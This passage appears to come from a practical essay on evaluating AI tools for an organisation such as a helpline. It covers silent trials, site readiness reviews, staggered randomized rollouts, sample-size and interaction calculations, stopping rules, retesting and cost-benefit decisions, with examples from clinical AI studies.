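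The manager should also consider what else the money could buy. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations have limited resources, so paying for these systems may leave less for other changes. If a short training course would bring most of the same gain, the helpline need not go further with the tool.

### Running the tool silently

In a *silent trial*, the tool processes real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see its output. Evaluators later compare the output with what happened. Old records are a weaker test, partly because they can include information that would not have been available when the tool had to answer (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, *STEP*, 2026).

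*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which ones will need surgery for a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney as blocked.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right. Adding age and side to the model hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, but many of the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team would have blamed the wrong condition if it had stopped at the difference in patients.

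The cut-off for flagging a kidney still needed adjusting. The team had set it to catch 90% of blocked kidneys, but on the repaired images it caught 98% or more and correctly cleared only about 30% of unblocked ones. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) similarly warns against copying thresholds from one hospital to another without resetting them on local samples.

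Running a tool on live cases also shows how often it gives no answer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs AI models at six Canadian hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs failed in about six weeks, all because the files retrieved did not contain the kind of images the models needed. An accuracy figure for the other 515 jobs would leave out these failures.

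When testing a chat assistant, the evaluator should give it the novices' own notes unedited, because an expert who tidied them up would add knowledge that the novices lack.

A silent trial can't show what people will do with the output. One of the Montreal models grades how well the right side of the heart pumps. With its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. A silent trial would have measured the model's accuracy but would not have shown that students gained almost four times as much as cardiologists from using it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials, most of which reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found on the spot.

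### Checking that the site can act on the answers

Before the tool affects clients or patients, the buyer should check that the organisation can run a live pilot. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes a review under five headings: approvals and workflow, data, human oversight, long-term funding, and legal requirements. The review rates a site as not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment.

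The review is based on two projects in a large public school system. One used photographs to estimate children's body measurements, so that schools could refer children who might need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but then needed more than six additional months to get approval and access to collect data at more schools. Wider use also depended on having somewhere to refer the children.

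The review has no scores or pass marks, and Legara and colleagues say that it is not a validated instrument. Two projects are too few to show that sites which do well on it get better results. Still, the review takes little effort and can reveal that nobody has the time or authority to act on the tool's answers. A table of conditions can miss this if it only records that reviewers exist.

### Giving it to ordinary staff

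The third step should include the people who would use the tool after a full launch, not just volunteers, with the support they would normally have. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against bundling AI with other changes, such as extra training or a better interface, but if the helpline will always give new users two hours of training, the test should include it. The test should exclude help from a vendor's engineer who will leave after the pilot.

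The helpline could assign the tool by case, by adviser or by team. Assigning it by case is efficient, but an adviser who learns an answer from the tool can reuse it in later cases without the tool, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Assigning it by adviser mostly avoids this problem, though advisers may still share answers.

In a *staggered rollout*, everyone eventually gets the tool, in random order. Suppose the helpline has five teams and one starts each month. In the third month, three teams have the tool and two do not, so the evaluator can compare them under the same conditions. Comparing each team before and after it gets the tool would also pick up other changes, such as easier questions in summer. Random order matters because managers may otherwise start with their best people, as they did at the American software company. But with only five teams, the estimate could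 be very imprecise, and from the fifth month on, no team is left without the tool to compare with.

The main analysis should count everyone assigned the tool, including those who never opened it. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that randomly gave caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Such a trial measures the effect of offering the tool, but it can't show whether the recommendations were good.

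### How many cases the test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the approximate number of cases in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting a rise from 26% to 36% takes about 330 per group, or 660 in all. The helpline handles that many in less than four weeks.

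Detecting a smaller effect takes many more cases, about 1,280 per group for a rise of 5 points. Even a successful test leaves the size of the gain quite uncertain. If the helpline found a gain of 10 points with 330 cases per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3 to 17 points.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends testing new claims about AI at the stricter 0.5% level, which would raise the number to about 560 per group. It allows looser thresholds for direct replications, and a buyer checking an effect someone else has found is in a similar position. For a decision about one helpline, 5% seems reasonable.

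The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the helpline assigns the tool by adviser, each adviser's cases will tend to turn out alike, and the number must be multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of cases per adviser and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. With 33 cases each and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.6. The helpline would then need about 860 cases per group, from 26 advisers in each.

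### Adding or removing one condition

The original office had experts who could spot a bad draft, so the helpline suspects that expert review matters. It can test this by randomly assigning cases to four groups, with and without the tool and with and without an expert checking the novices' answers. Suppose the true success rates are these:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect of the tool |
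|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 26% | 36% | 10 points |
| Expert review of novices' answers | 32% | 50% | 18 points |

The group with review but no tool is easy to leave out. Without it, the manager would see success rise from 26% to 50% and might credit the tool with all 24 percentage points, although review alone adds 6.

The interaction is 18 − 10 = 8 points. Detecting it would take about 1,090 cases in each of the four groups, or nearly 4,400 in all, compared with 660 for the tool's effect. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many cases as detecting an average effect of the same size, because an interaction compares two effects that are each measured on half of the cases. The interaction here is also smaller than the tool's effect, and halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it.

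A site that already has reviewers can learn something about what would happen if it removed them, without putting clients at risk. It can save each draft before the review, let the reviewer correct it as usual, and have someone score both versions later. Comparing the scores shows which errors would have reached clients without the review. It can't show whether advisers would have been more careful if they had known nobody would check.

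### What a small site can do instead

If a small helpline has already decided to buy the tool and only wants to know whether to pay for review as well, it can compare the tool alone with the tool plus review instead of measuring the interaction. In this example, detecting the difference between 36% and 50% takes about 190 cases per group. The comparison won't show how much of the gain depends on the tool, but the manager may not need to know that.

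Several small sites can also run the same test and combine their results. Each site should use the same definition of success and report the success rate and number of cases for every group.

The manager can also combine a small local test with the forecast. The forecast was a gain of 10 points, with an interval from about −3 to 23. Suppose the helpline tests 100 cases per group and finds a gain of 4 points. The two estimates are about equally precise, so the combined estimate is about 7 points, with an interval from −2 to 16. This calculation assumes that chance is the only source of error in the forecast. If the manager suspects that the helpline differs from the original office in some unmeasured way, the local result deserves more weight.

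### Rules for stopping and for testing again

The manager should decide before the rollout what results would make the helpline pause the tool. Suppose 2% of clients now get seriously wrong advice. One rule would be to check the first 100 answers given with the tool and pause if six or more are seriously wrong. Under this rule, the chance of pausing would be less than 2% if the tool makes no difference, and about 82% if the tool raises the rate to 8%. The helpline should not declare success early in a similar way, because someone who checks every week and stops at the first good result will often mistake chance for a real improvement.

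The tool's effect can fade later. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's performance varies because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues conclude in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that each hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. They would want an explanation if a model that uses information about how a hospital operates performed equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

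Youssef and colleagues make a strong case for local testing, but they go too far in wanting it to replace tests elsewhere. A buyer choosing among twenty products can't test them all, and results from other sites help narrow the list. They also say local validation can assess usefulness, but the silent trials they recommend can measure only accuracy. Assessing usefulness also requires the third step.

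Which tests to repeat depends on what changed. If the vendor replaces the model, the helpline can run the new version on saved cases from the silent trial and then on live ones. A new record system requires another silent trial to check the tool's inputs. If experienced advisers leave, the tool's effect on the remaining staff may change even if its answers are just as good. Only another comparison between people with and without the tool can measure that change. Mukundan and colleagues suggest naming these triggers for retesting in advance, along with the person who can suspend the tool.

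Ratings from users are a poor substitute for retesting. In Montreal, 78.1% of clinicians' ratings were positive, but they covered only 14.9% of the reports, and clinicians looked more often at flagged or disputed cases. The helpline could instead keep handling a random 5% of cases without the tool. Over a year, those 500 cases would let it estimate the tool's effect to within about four percentage points. If the tool raises the share of cases solved by 10 points, about 50 fewer cases would be solved that year because of the test.

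### The decision for the helpline

To choose, the manager needs to know the costs as well as the effects. Suppose each extra solved case saves the helpline £40 in repeat calls and the tool costs £20,000 a year. An expert takes five minutes to review each of the novices' 8,000 cases, which costs another £20,000 at £30 an hour.

*FLARE* (2026) describes a similar way to estimate the cost of AI adoption, multiplying staff time by pay and giving low, expected and high figures. But its worked example, a tool that detects blocked arteries on brain scans, assumes no billed human oversight. If the helpline made the same assumption, its estimate would leave out half of its yearly bill.

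| Decision | Cases solved | Value of extra cases | Cost | Net gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer as is | 36% | £40,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Supply expert review | 50% | £96,000 | £40,000 | £56,000 |
| Build the review into the product | 50%, if it works as well | £96,000 | £20,000, plus £50,000 once | £26,000 |
| Do not transfer | 26% | None | None | None |

**Transferring the tool as it is** pays for itself if it adds at least 5 points. The estimate of 10 is well above that, but the interval runs from 3 to 17, so the result could be anything from a loss of £8,000 to a gain of £48,000. The gain also differs between the two groups of staff. Novices gain 5 points on 8,000 cases, which is worth £16,000. If the vendor charges by the case, their share of the licence costs the same amount, so the helpline could restrict the tool to experts and lose nothing. Mukundan and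 colleagues would allow only the use that the evidence supports, and they want such limits built into the software and staff procedures because a warning in a manual may change little.

**Supplying the missing condition** is the best choice in the first year, provided the helpline can find the reviewers. Review adds 6 points without the tool and more with it. If it added only 6 points with the tool too, paying for it would improve the net gain by just £4,000.

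**Building the condition into the product** might mean adding a check that asks novices for missing facts and compares each draft with its source. One helpline would need two and a half years to recover the £50,000 cost from savings on reviewers. Ten similar helplines sharing the cost would recover it in three months, because the check has to be paid for only once. But nobody knows yet whether the check would work as well as an expert, so the helpline would have to test this new version of the tool before letting the reviewers go.

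**Not transferring the tool** is right if the rollout shows a gain of less than 5 points and the helpline can't find reviewers or afford the check. It is also right if serious errors rise, however many more cases get solved. The manager should write down which condition was not met, because the decision may change when the helpline hires more experts or the vendor improves the product.

### Whether testing is worth the time and money

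Testing can be slow. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial that took six months to cover 1,052 admissions. A vendor may replace its model sooner than that. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that AI changes too fast for traditional experiments to keep up. It also acknowledges that some teams will find the full set of guidelines demanding, and that nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research.

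For the helpline, the objection is weak. The randomized test takes less than a month. Leaving 330 cases without the tool means about 33 fewer solved cases, worth £1,300. Spending ten minutes judging the outcome of each of the 660 cases would add £3,300. The total, £4,600, is less than three months of the licence fee, and the test could save the helpline from paying £20,000 a year for a tool that doesn't help.

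Much of the work can also be reused for the next model, including the baseline, the saved cases, the scoring rules and the software for random assignment. Campanella and colleagues built reusable software for silent trials of AI that reads tissue slides, but they have not measured how much work it saves. Three institutions have used it, and each still had to connect its own records and computers.

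Some checks are now almost free. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes an AI agent that tests how simulated changes in inputs affect an image-reading model. An audit takes five to ten minutes and costs less than $0.50. A site can use it to reject a fragile model early, but a simulation covers only the changes somebody thought to include, so it might miss a problem such as a mix-up between JPEG and PNG files.

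The objection is much stronger when the outcome is rare. To detect a fall in hospital deaths from 1.8% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 28,000 patients per group, and a single hospital could take years to enroll that many. The hospital could instead measure something the tool affects more directly, such as how soon patients get antibiotics, and rely on other evidence that earlier treatment saves lives. Or it could join a trial with other hospitals.

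The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching validation to the scope of the deployment and the clinical consequences, instead of setting one minimum for every model. If an office wants a cheap writing aid whose mistakes are obvious and easy to undo, a formal trial could cost more than the tool. The manager may as well let people try it and cancel the subscription if they stop using it.
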